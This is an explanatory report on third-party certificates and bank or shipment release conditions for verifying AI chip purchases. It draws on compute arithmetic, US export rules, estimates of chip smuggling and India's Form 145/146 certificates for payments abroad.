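# Third-party certificates and payment controls for verifying purchases of AI compute

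## The idea of a certificate before release, and the background to it

A certificate before release is a rule that money or goods may not move until an independent party has signed a statement about the deal. Here the deal would be a purchase of AI compute, meaning the specialised chips, or rented time on them, that developers use to train and run AI models. Suppose a company orders 10,000 training chips from a manufacturer abroad. It declares the order to an authority, giving the type and number of chips, the price, the site where they will run and the people who own the company. An outsider who could lose a professional licence over a false certificate, such as an accountant or a testing laboratory, checks the declaration against the contract, the invoice, the company register and perhaps the chips themselves. The outsider then signs a certificate that lists the checks and their results.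 The bank pays only once it has received the certificate. In another version of the scheme, the seller may not ship the chips without it.

The outside party is called the attestor, and its signed statement is an attestation in the auditing sense. In computing, the same word refers to a chip's cryptographic proof of facts about itself. The rule that holds back the money or the chips is called a release condition. A lighter version has no attestor. The buyer files with the authority, and the bank or seller asks only for proof of the filing.

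No country is known to require an accountant's certificate for a purchase of AI compute, but some existing rules are similar. India requires an accountant's certificate before certain payments abroad, and the United States requires a laboratory test before Nvidia's H200 chips can be shipped to China. The rest of the scheme exists only in proposals, most of which were written with other mechanisms in mind.

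### Chips, FLOP and TPP

Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers an enormous number of times. An AI chip is a processor that does many of these steps at once. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which companies first built to draw images for video games. The best known come from the American firm Nvidia.

One multiplication or addition of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The abbreviation causes trouble because FLOP is a quantity of work while FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a cloud company can get from one to the other with its ordinary billing data, since it charges by the chip-hour:

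total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the 10,000 chips in the example were H100s running at 40% of their peak, they would do 4 × 10^18 operations a second. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of that year's most powerful AI systems at about 10^25 FLOP. The chips in the example could do that much work in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

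American export rules measure chips, rather than training runs, by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. This matches The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The order of 10,000 chips would come to about 160 million TPP. A record of the purchase bears directly on TPP because it covers the capacity the buyer acquired. It bears only indirectly on FLOP, which depend on what the buyer then ran and for how long.

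At 30,000 dollars a chip, a round figure in line with reported H100 prices in 2023 and 2024, an order of 10,000 chips costs 300 million dollars, before the servers, the networking and the building. Few developers can afford that, which is why so many rent chips instead. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 50 million dollars for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

Very few firms can make such chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures approximately 90% of the most advanced ones. Chip factories depend on machines that print tiny patterns onto silicon, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines for the finest patterns. Sales are less concentrated than they were. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites an estimate by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements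 with leading AI developers has dropped to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025, as developers turn to rival suppliers and to their own chips. A scheme that covered only Nvidia's invoices would therefore miss a good deal more today than two years ago.

This concentration is one reason the UN board regards compute as one of the most promising things to verify. The others are that frontier training needs a great deal of compute (the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade), that the hardware fills large data centres that are hard to overlook, and that its performance can be measured. A chip is in one place at a time and a seller can refuse to hand it over, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost while the original stays where it was.

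The number of chips is only a proxy for danger. Egan and Heim note that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, and that some specialised models of concern, such as those in biochemistry, never needed much compute.

### Who would want such a check

An export authority is the most obvious customer. The United States has controlled sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS needs to know where chips will end up and who ultimately owns or controls the buyer (its beneficial owner), but declarations on both points can be false. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Singapore's government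 confirmed it had investigated Megaspeed, a local company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, over "potential false declarations". The case concerned servers that left Singapore for Malaysia and may have travelled on from there. The suspicion was unproven at that point, but an independent check before shipment is meant to address this kind of doubt.

A government may also want to know which domestic developers are acquiring enough compute to train a frontier model. The UN board describes rules in the EU, the United States and China under which developers report on their own systems, and adds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Certified purchase records would let the authority check a developer's own reports. For this purpose, a developer's total purchases across many orders matter more than any single order.

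International agreements are the most demanding use. If states agreed to limit large training runs, each would want evidence that the others were complying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask readers to imagine the United States and China checking each other's compliance with a bilateral deal. The party that might cheat is then a state with ample resources, which may well supervise the banks and license the accountants.

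### Payment records in the literature on verification

Wasil and colleagues gave an early account of how financial records could help detect unauthorised training runs or data centres. "Financial intelligence" is one of the ten detection methods they list, and one of the five that a government could use without the consent of the country under suspicion. Banks would flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware and monitor payments to known chip makers, and the authorities would compare the results with customs data. A payment with no matching import, or a surge of imports beyond what a region's declared facilities need, would give investigators a lead. The paper cites as a precedent the American system of suspicious activity reports, in which one bank's report in the early 2010s led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of over 100 million dollars.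 It names shell companies as a weakness of the method, because these firms have no real business and exist to hide who is paying.

Flagging payments is a form of monitoring, not a condition for releasing the money. The bank informs the authority but does not necessarily hold the payment, and no third party has vouched for the purchase.

Later work focuses on the hardware. Scher and Thiergart propose establishing where the chips are at some starting date, through self-reports and physical inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then tracking them with cameras or on-chip mechanisms. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to find and many scattered sites may become able to work as one. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also focus on chips, because they are the input on which states can most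 easily place verifiable controls. They think states cannot yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

Purchase records play a modest part in such a system. They could help to establish the opening inventory, and they could show an inspector that a company has paid for more chips than it has presented for inspection. Their appeal is mostly that invoices, company registers and auditors are already available. The UN board expects that sophisticated on-chip verification would take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's hardware, and that verification would have to start with other techniques such as self-reporting.

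The same board describes one arrangement that does include a release condition. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would verify the notification before granting access to large-scale computing. The rule would cover only large training runs.

### Know-your-customer rules for compute providers

That arrangement is one of several proposals that borrow from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to establish who its clients are. Egan and Heim proposed a version for companies that rent out AI compute. The government would set a threshold in total FLOP, at first around the amount used for models like GPT-4, and review it regularly. The provider would track each customer's chip-hours and check any customer nearing the threshold before it got there. These checks would collect proof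 of incorporation, the names of directors and beneficial owners, and a broad statement of purpose. The provider would then report customers who fitted a high-risk profile set by the government, and refuse those whom the rules barred.

Their main argument for starting with rented compute is that access can be revoked. Once a chip has gone abroad, nobody can recall it or control its use, while a provider can shut off a customer at any time. They concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to check, a difficulty any attestor would share, and that some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data. They suggest looking instead at the type of cluster ordered, how its chips connect and how many hours they run, since these tend to differ between training a model and merely using one. They are not very worried about cost. Financial institutions in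 the United States spent an estimated 40.7 billion dollars on financial-crime compliance in 2022, but a high compute threshold would cover only a handful of customers.

The idea then made uneven progress in Washington. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs. The AGORA database of AI policy documents lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. President Biden's order of October 2023, which had called for reporting on foreign use of American cloud services, was revoked in January 2025, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access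 to AI Chips* (2026).

Renting chips stayed largely outside export law. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the law covered the export of items, and a Chinese firm that used chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet received no item. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS acted by regulation in November.

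According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier has needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to certain companies. The new rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country on the American arms-embargo list, such as China. Sites that share workloads count as one. The order in the opening example is about thirteen times the 12 million TPP threshold. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects the supplier to obtain and keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns those customers, and a supplier that cannot get this information must resolve the matter before proceeding.

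Part of what Egan and Heim proposed is now law, in altered form. BIS counts capacity instead of work done in FLOP, and it asks about ties to particular countries instead of screening every very large customer. The rule creates something close to a release condition, because chips should not leave until certain papers are in order, but the data centre supplies those papers and is a party to the deal. The rule's legal basis is also open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and had pressed for the Remote Access Security Act.

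Sellers have begun to set their own conditions. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that the company will also require customers outside the United States that rent out AI chips to install software that can track the chips' location. She adds that congressional leaders had agreed to attach a Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, but it was not yet law in early December 2026.

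### The argument in four premises

None of these measures puts an independent professional between the declaration and the release. The case for doing so rests on four premises.

1. A certificate can establish something that matters. An attestor can compare a declaration with documents and, if the rule demands it, with chips in a crate. That goes to correctness, whether the declared facts are true. Authorities usually care about completeness as well, whether the buyer declared everything it should have.
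2. The money or the chips pass a point where somebody can hold them. It might be the buyer's bank, the seller's warehouse or, for rented compute, the moment when a provider opens access. Whoever stands there has to recognise the deal as a purchase of compute and have the legal power to refuse it.
3. There are competent attestors, and they report truthfully. They need the skill to tell a real order from a staged one, and reason to withhold a signature even when the buyer is paying the fee.
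4. Buyers cannot cheaply escape. A rule of this kind has a threshold, a value or an amount of computing power above which it applies. Splitting means dividing one purchase among several payments, orders or buyers so that each stays below it, and the standard answer is aggregation, which adds related purchases together before applying the threshold. Relabelling means misdescribing the goods, the buyer, the destination, the purpose or the type of deal so that the rule seems not to apply.

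The scheme works only if all four premises hold. A truthful certificate that arrives after the chips have shipped is too late to stop them, and a well-guarded payment channel achieves little if a buyer can avoid it by renaming the goods. How strong each premise must be depends on who is using the scheme. A domestic regulator that wants a rough picture of the industry can tolerate some missed orders, but for an export authority a single diverted shipment of 10,000 chips is a serious failure. Under a treaty, the third premise becomes much harder to satisfy because the rival state would also have to trust the attestors.

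## What a certificate about a compute purchase can prove

The first premise is that a certificate can establish something that matters. How much it establishes depends on the work the signer did before signing. Accountants sign several kinds of statement that look alike to an outsider but commit the signer to very different things, and a rule that required only "an accountant's certificate" would not specify which kind to provide.

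### What the signature means

In the earlier example of an order for 10,000 H100 chips, the weakest document is a self-declaration, which the buyer signs alone. Making a false declaration may be an offence, but nobody outside the company has checked what it says.

Agreed-upon procedures add an outside attestor, who carries out a list of checks that the parties settle in advance and reports the result of each. The checks might be that the number of chips on the invoice matches the contract and that the account on the payment order belongs to the seller. Under PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, a standard from the American regulator for auditors of listed companies, the attestor gives no opinion, and only the parties who agreed to the list may use the report. Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) explains that the American accounting profession's own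 standards now also allow a report for general use. Under either set of standards, readers must draw their own conclusions from the findings.

In an assurance engagement the attestor does draw a conclusion. The international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, based its own standards for examinations and reviews on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

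For limited assurance, which Americans call a review, the attestor tends to rely on questioning the buyer's staff and checking whether the figures look plausible. The attestor may examine fewer items and seek less evidence from outside the company than for reasonable assurance. The conclusion is worded negatively, stating that nothing has come to the attestor's attention to suggest that the declaration is materially wrong. It must raise readers' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential, but its strength can range from that minimum to just short of reasonable assurance, so the report has to summarise the work done.

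For reasonable assurance, which is called an examination in the United States, the attestor works out where the declaration could be wrong and gathers evidence until the risk of a mistaken conclusion is acceptably low. The attestor then gives a positive opinion that the declaration is fairly stated "in all material respects". This is not a guarantee, because attestors test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

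A laboratory test can show that the processors in a crate match their label and run at a certain speed, but it can't show who owns the buyer. An accountant may use the laboratory's findings as expert evidence after checking the laboratory's competence and objectivity, but remains solely responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on outside experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

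An assurance engagement could catch a diversion that a fixed list of checks would miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes from an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that 2.5 billion dollars' worth of chips went to a front company that was passing servers on to China, and that the company had no capacity to store or use what it was buying. An attestor with a list covering the contract, the invoice and the company register might have found nothing wrong. In an assurance engagement, the attestor must investigate further when something suggests a material error, and a buyer with nowhere to put its servers ought to prompt that. The 10,000 H100s in the example order would draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, so an attestor could ask to see the power contract.

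Agreed-upon procedures have several advantages. The authority picks the checks, every buyer faces the same ones, a bank clerk can read the results, and buyers with poor records can still use them. The Journal of Accountancy's article describes an imaginary day-care centre whose owner wants an accountant to vouch for its compliance with childcare rules. Her own controls give her no reasonable basis for claiming compliance, so she cannot have an examination or a review and settles for agreed-upon procedures. AICPA's *SSAE No. 21 At a Glance* (2020) covers a "direct examination", in which the accountant, rather than the client, does the measuring, but the article says this service is not available for compliance with regulations. A company without a reliable inventory of its chips would probably also be limited to agreed-upon procedures.

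A certificate can mix levels of assurance. IAASB allows separate conclusions on separate aspects of a declaration, so a certificate could give reasonable assurance on the number and price of the chips and limited assurance on the buyer's ownership. The rule would need to specify how large an error counts as material, since 5% of the example order is 500 chips, worth 15 million dollars. It would also need to specify which conclusion the bank must receive before releasing the money. An attestor who cannot get enough evidence may still issue a report, with a qualified conclusion or a statement that no conclusion is possible, and that report would satisfy a bank instructed only to wait for one.

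Even reasonable assurance does not rule out a well-made deception, because the attestor may accept documents as genuine unless there is reason to doubt them or the engagement is specifically about their authenticity. Evidence from sources other than the buyer is generally more reliable, so it would help if the attestor confirmed the order directly with the seller instead of relying on the buyer's copy.

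*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes resistance to deception in a separate scale for audits of AI developers' safety and security, which has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, they have more access to non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, and the paper describes both AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. A single purchase is much easier to check than a developer's safety practices, since the seller and the bank hold their own records of it. Still, the scale shows that "assurance" does not always mean deception has been ruled out.

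### From the invoice to a training run

An authority cares about a purchase because of what the buyer might do with the chips, and several steps lie between the two.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer ordered 10,000 H100s | Contract and invoice, confirmed with the seller | Accountant |
| The buyer paid for them | Bank records | Accountant |
| The chips arrived | Shipping and customs papers, warehouse receipts | Accountant |
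| The chips are installed at the declared site | A count on site, with serial numbers | Accountant with technical help |
| They can perform a given number of FLOP | Specifications, tests, details of the power supply and network | Engineer or laboratory |
| They trained a particular model | Records of what the machines ran | Specialists with access to the data centre |

An accountant can verify events only up to the count of installed chips, and a certificate issued before the payment or the chips are released covers even less. If the bank holds the payment until it receives the certificate, the buyer has paid at most a deposit, and the chips have probably not moved. The attestor can vouch for the contract, the invoice, the seller's account and the buyer's identity, but not for delivery or installation, which are still only planned. If the chips are held instead of the payment, the attestor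 can also open the crates. In either case, the IAASB's standard does not require any further checks after the date of the report.

Chips can go missing between delivery and installation. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation over possible false declarations, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 across the company's sites. There may be an innocent explanation, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. A truthful certificate for every import would not have revealed the gap, because finding it required counting the chips on site.

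For the step from chips to FLOP, suppose that the buyer runs all 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 40% of their peak speed:

10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP. The training run in the example used three times the European threshold and less than a third of the Californian one. If it continued for about 290 days, it would pass the Californian threshold too.

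The certificate supports only two of the figures in this calculation, the number of chips and, through the model name or a laboratory test, their peak speed. The 40% and the 90 days are assumptions about what the buyer will do. At peak speed, the chips could perform 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days on 16-bit numbers, and about twice that on 8-bit numbers. The certificate can therefore establish the maximum this order could contribute in a given time, but not a minimum, because the buyer may never use the chips. It also cannot establish a maximum for the buyer's training as a whole, because the buyer may own or rent other chips.

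An authority can also calculate how many chips a developer would need to reach a given amount of compute. At 40% of peak performance, reaching 10^25 FLOP within 90 days takes about 3,200 H100s. A certified order of that size would be a good reason to ask a developer about its plans, though it wouldn't prove what they are.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors also distinguish correctness, which is whether the material a state has declared is there, from completeness, which is whether the state has declared everything. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the material that Iraq had declared. It learned the extent of Iraq's undeclared weapons programme only after the war. The agency later obtained wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

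*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem for AI in the same way. States would need to verify that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The second task means accounting for everything that known data centres do and making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The paper describes six layers of verification: security features on the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Accountants' certificates are not among them, but they could help account for known data centres by showing how many chips a site ought to contain.

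A certificate can show only whether the buyer's declaration is correct, because the attestor starts from that declaration. If a buyer declares an order of 10,000 chips, the attestor compares that order with the evidence. The attestor would not check a second order that the same buyer placed through a cousin's company and didn't declare, because nobody would have hired an attestor to look at it.

A broader declaration would narrow this gap somewhat. The IAASB counts omissions as misstatements, so if the form asked for every chip the company had acquired that year, leaving some out would make the declaration wrong. The attestor could then start from the company's payments and asset register and look for purchases missing from the form. The search would still cover only the companies that came forward, and only the books they made available. The attestor also relies on the client to supply all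 the relevant information, and the standard requires the attestor to ask for a written statement that the client has done so.

Showing that a buyer's declarations are complete requires records that the buyer does not control. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an example from trade statistics. In 2024–25, China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap of roughly 3 billion dollars consistent with smuggling. The gap does not prove smuggling, since two countries' trade figures can differ for other reasons, but reviewing individual declarations could not have revealed it.

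Estimated demand is another cross-check. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from workloads that China's AI industry needs the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. The author's colleague counted about 2.7 million from shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and access to Western cloud services. The author admits to a good deal of guesswork. A comparison this coarse could not reveal one hidden order of 10,000 chips, which would be less than 0.4% of the total.

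### How much the present declarations miss

Export controls already depend on declarations about who is buying chips and where the chips will go. The volume of smuggling therefore roughly measures how much gets past these declarations when no independent attestor checks them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median equals 66 orders like the one in the example and would be about a third of China's total compute.

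Epoch estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it listed the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. It discounted these for allegations that might be false and shipments that might never have arrived, then scaled the result up to account for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each was likely to handle and added an allowance for chips that bypass them, which gave about 700,000. The final figure combines simulated results from both methods, with more weight on the export side because the indictments contain specific quantities.

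The largest unknown is how much diversion is detected. Epoch assumes a median of about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80%, but a note gives 10 to 60%. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. The blended range is also narrower than the range from either side. Epoch acknowledges that averaging the simulations narrows it, so the real uncertainty may well be greater.

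An earlier estimate by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) was similar, with a median of around 140,000 chips for 2024 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's median for the same year is 169,000. Epoch modelled its grey-market estimate closely on the CNAS method, so the agreement provides less confidence than two independent estimates would.

The smuggling total also combines two kinds of failure that a certificate would affect differently. If the Supermicro allegations are true, the front company bought its servers openly from a legitimate manufacturer. That would be a failure of correctness, because the sale was recorded but the stated buyer was not the real customer. An attestor who asked where the servers would run might have stopped some of these sales. Chips that change hands several times before crossing a border are more often a failure of completeness. Epoch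 does not estimate how much of the total comes from each kind of failure, so we can't tell from its figure how many of the 660,000 a certificate would have caught.

### Old stock, resale and a change of purpose

A scheme that started tomorrow would begin with a very large stock of uncertified chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) equates 1 million H100-equivalents with about 5% of its estimated total, which implies that roughly 20 million already existed in April 2026. An attestor could certify what a company holds on a given day, and the IAASB notes that assurance about a point in time is generally easier to obtain than assurance about a period. These certificates would help build the opening inventory that Scher and Thiergart have in mind. They would not reveal that a developer had left 5,000 older chips off the list and later run them alongside a certified order of 10,000. If all the chips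 were the same type, the developer would have 50% more capacity than the certified order alone provides.

If a buyer resells the chips, the certificate is still a true record of the original purchase, but it no longer shows who owns them. The incentive to sell can be strong. According to Epoch, resale prices for smuggled chips may be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China. An authority could require a new certificate for each resale, but an owner who wants to hide the sale will not apply for one. It could also make certificates expire unless an inspection confirmed that the chips were still in place, much as Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them stop holding.

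A change of purpose leaves even fewer records. A company may buy 10,000 H100s to serve an existing model to its customers and later use them to train a new one. The chips stay in the same building under the same owner, so there is no new payment or shipment to trigger another check. Under the assumptions above, the training run would pass the EU's threshold after 29 days.

At the time of the order, an attestor can record signs of what the buyer intends. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster and the connections between its chips, which would help here because a buyer who orders the fastest networking may plan to train models as well as serve customers. But the attestor cannot certify the buyer's intention, which may change next year. An authority would therefore do better to count every certified chip as possible training capacity, whatever purpose the buyer declared. To learn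 what the chips did, it would need evidence from inside the data centre. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical tools for collecting this evidence, on and around the chips, will remain possible to circumvent until research has made substantial progress.

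## A certificate before the bank pays: India's rule for payments abroad

India's tax rules contain the closest working model of a professional certificate tied to a payment. When an Indian company pays a foreign one, it must work out whether India may tax the payment, deduct any tax due and send only the rest abroad. For larger taxable payments, an accountant usually has to certify the tax calculation before the money leaves. *Withholding Taxes u/s 195 of Income-tax Act, 1961 and Form 15CA/CB*, a handbook from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), presents the deduction as a way to protect India's tax base, since a foreign company with no establishment in the country might otherwise pay no Indian tax.

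The accountant's certificate is Form 146, and the payer's own declaration is Form 145. They were called Forms 15CB and 15CA respectively until 2026, when a new income tax law came into force. Rule 220, set out in the Income Tax Department's *Furnishing of information for payment to a non-resident, not being a company*, governs both forms. It replaced Rule 37BB (Income Tax Department, *Furnishing of information for payment to a non-resident, not being a company*, 2025), which had the same threshold and list of exempt payments.

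### From the contract to the payment

Suppose an Indian developer owes an American consultancy 20,000 dollars for a service that India may tax. The Income Tax Department's guidance note *Form No. 146* sets out the first steps. The developer picks a chartered accountant, adds the accountant's membership number to its account on the department's website and assigns the form. The accountant examines the invoice and the contract and works out the tax. To claim the lower rate in a tax treaty, the developer must also supply a certificate showing where the consultancy is resident for tax.

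The blank certificate, the Income Tax Department's *Form No. 146*, has 34 numbered items. They cover the two parties, the bank, the amount, the proposed date and the type of payment. They also cover whether the payment is taxable under Indian law, whether a treaty changes the answer, and how much tax the payer has deducted. At the end, the accountant declares that he or she has examined the agreement and the relevant books and documents, and that the details are "true and correct". That wording is more absolute than the "in all material respects" of an assurance opinion, but the accountant may do less work to support it. The form requires the accountant to examine documents, but not to contact the foreign company or see what the payer is buying.

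Once the accountant has signed electronically, the developer enters the certificate's acknowledgement number in Form 145, and the website fills in much of the declaration. The website then marks the certificate "consumed", so it cannot be used for a second filing. The developer sends Form 145 to its bank, which then sends the money. The form includes the accountant's name and the certificate's document number, but the bank does not necessarily receive the certificate itself.

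Rule 220 requires the payer to deliver the form before the payment, but it does not expressly order the bank to refuse a payment without it. Chinmay (2026), in *Form 15CA and 15CB*, a guide for the payments company EximPe, says the bank cannot release the money until the form arrives. The Income Tax Department's FAQ, *Form No. 145 (Earlier Form No. 15CA)*, describes the copy for the bank as mandatory. In practice, the form is a condition for releasing the money as long as the bank insists on receiving it. The rule does not require the bank to check the accountant's work.

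The tax department does its checking later. Banks report their foreign payments to it every quarter on another form, described in the Income Tax Department's *Form No. 147*. According to the department's *Form No. 145*, it selects declarations for verification based on risk, and an officer then examines the transactions. A declaration can matter for years. In a case before India's income tax tribunal, ITAT, the department had reopened General Motors' assessment for 2014-15 because a Form 15CA described payments to the company as fees for technical services. General Motors was still answering the department's questions in November 2020.

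A payer may withdraw Form 145 within seven days of filing it, which also cancels the linked certificate. The department's guidance does not make withdrawal depend on whether the bank has paid. This may not matter much for tax, because the department can pursue the payer afterwards. An authority that wanted chip purchases to depend on the certificate would have to alert the bank to a withdrawal immediately, or forbid withdrawal after payment.

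### Which payments need a certificate

The threshold is 5 lakh (500,000) rupees in a tax year. This is between 5,000 and 6,000 dollars, or roughly a fifth of the price of one H100. Form 145 has four parts, and the payer fills in the one that fits the payment.

| Part of Form 145 | Payment | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Taxable, and the year's total is 5 lakh rupees or less | None |
| B | Taxable, and the year's total is above 5 lakh | From the Assessing Officer, a tax official |
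| C | Taxable, and the year's total is above 5 lakh | From an accountant (Form 146) |
| D | Not taxable in India, whatever the amount | None |

The 5 lakh threshold applies to the year's total payments. Chinmay gives the example of four payments of 1.5 lakh to the same supplier. Each is well below the threshold, but the fourth brings the total to 6 lakh and needs a certificate.

Over the past five years, Indian accountants have filed about 1.2 million certificates a year and payers have filed 4.4 to 4.5 million declarations a year, so a little over a quarter of the declarations came with a certificate. A compute scheme that certified a thousand purchases a year would add less than 0.1% to the number of certificates these accountants already sign. The figures are good evidence that the procedure can run on a national scale, but no evidence that the certificates are accurate.

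### Importing the chips

If the buyer in the earlier order of 10,000 H100s for 300 million dollars were Indian and the seller foreign, the buyer would normally need neither form. Rule 220 waives the declaration for a payment that India does not tax and that falls into one of 33 listed categories. Each category has a purpose code from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. Code S0101 is for advance payments against imports and S0102 is for settling an import invoice, so the waiver covers both the deposit on the chips and the balance.

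The waiver applies only if the sale is not taxable in India, which is usually the case when a foreign seller has no establishment there. If the seller made the sale through an Indian branch, the payment might be taxable and the buyer might need a certificate. A separate charge for installing the servers could also be taxable, although the treaty between India and the United States excludes services closely linked to a sale of goods from the technical fees that India may tax.

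The tax department learns of the import payment because the bank's quarterly report also covers exempt payments. But the bank has 15 days after the quarter ends to file, so a report on a payment made in early January might not arrive until mid-April, when the chips could already be running. The purpose code is also very broad, since a bank would use S0102 for a shipment of either H100s or cooking oil.

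If the developer bought from an Indian distributor instead, its payment would stay inside India and Rule 220 would not apply. The distributor would pay the foreign manufacturer, but as an importer of goods it would have the same exemption.

### Renting the chips

Now suppose that the developer rents 10,000 H100s from an American cloud provider for 90 days, enough for the training run of about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP calculated earlier. At an assumed price of 2.50 dollars per chip-hour, the bill would be:

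10,000 chips × 2,160 hours × 2.50 dollars = 54 million dollars

That is about ten thousand times the 5 lakh threshold. None of the 33 exempt categories is for cloud computing, so the developer has to file Form 145. Whether it also needs an accountant's certificate depends on whether India may tax the rent.

For years the tax department maintained that India could tax payments to foreign cloud providers. It pursued Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, after learning that the Indian online retailer Snapdeal had paid AWS for "Hosting and Bandwidth Charges" without deducting tax. Officials assessed AWS on income of about 2.5 billion rupees for 2014-15 and 10.1 billion for 2016-17. They argued that customers were paying to use Amazon's equipment. India's treaty with the United States treats such payments as royalties, which India may tax at up to 10%. They also argued that AWS was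 providing technical services that passed on knowledge or skill, and India may tax payments for those too.

The Delhi High Court rejected both arguments in *The Commissioner of Income Tax versus Amazon Web Services, Inc* (2025). It reasoned that AWS uses its own machines to provide a standard service and does not place any hardware at a customer's exclusive disposal. It also found that AWS support staff help customers use the platform but do not hand over a technology. Nobody had alleged that AWS had a permanent establishment in India, so its ordinary business profits were not in dispute. The tax department tried to appeal, but two judges of the Supreme Court of India dismissed its petitions in August 2026 in *Commissioner of Income Tax versus Amazon Web Services Inc* (2026), finding no case for interference and giving no further reasons.

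The developer would therefore use Part D, for untaxed payments, and would need no certificate. This is an inference from Rule 220, because the courts were deciding Amazon's tax bill and did not discuss the forms. If it is right, a developer needs no accountant's signature before paying to buy or rent 10,000 chips. A far smaller payment might need one if India could tax it. For example, if the developer paid American consultants 7,000 dollars to teach its engineers how to run a cluster, the treaty would probably treat the fee as payment for passing on technical skill, which India could tax.

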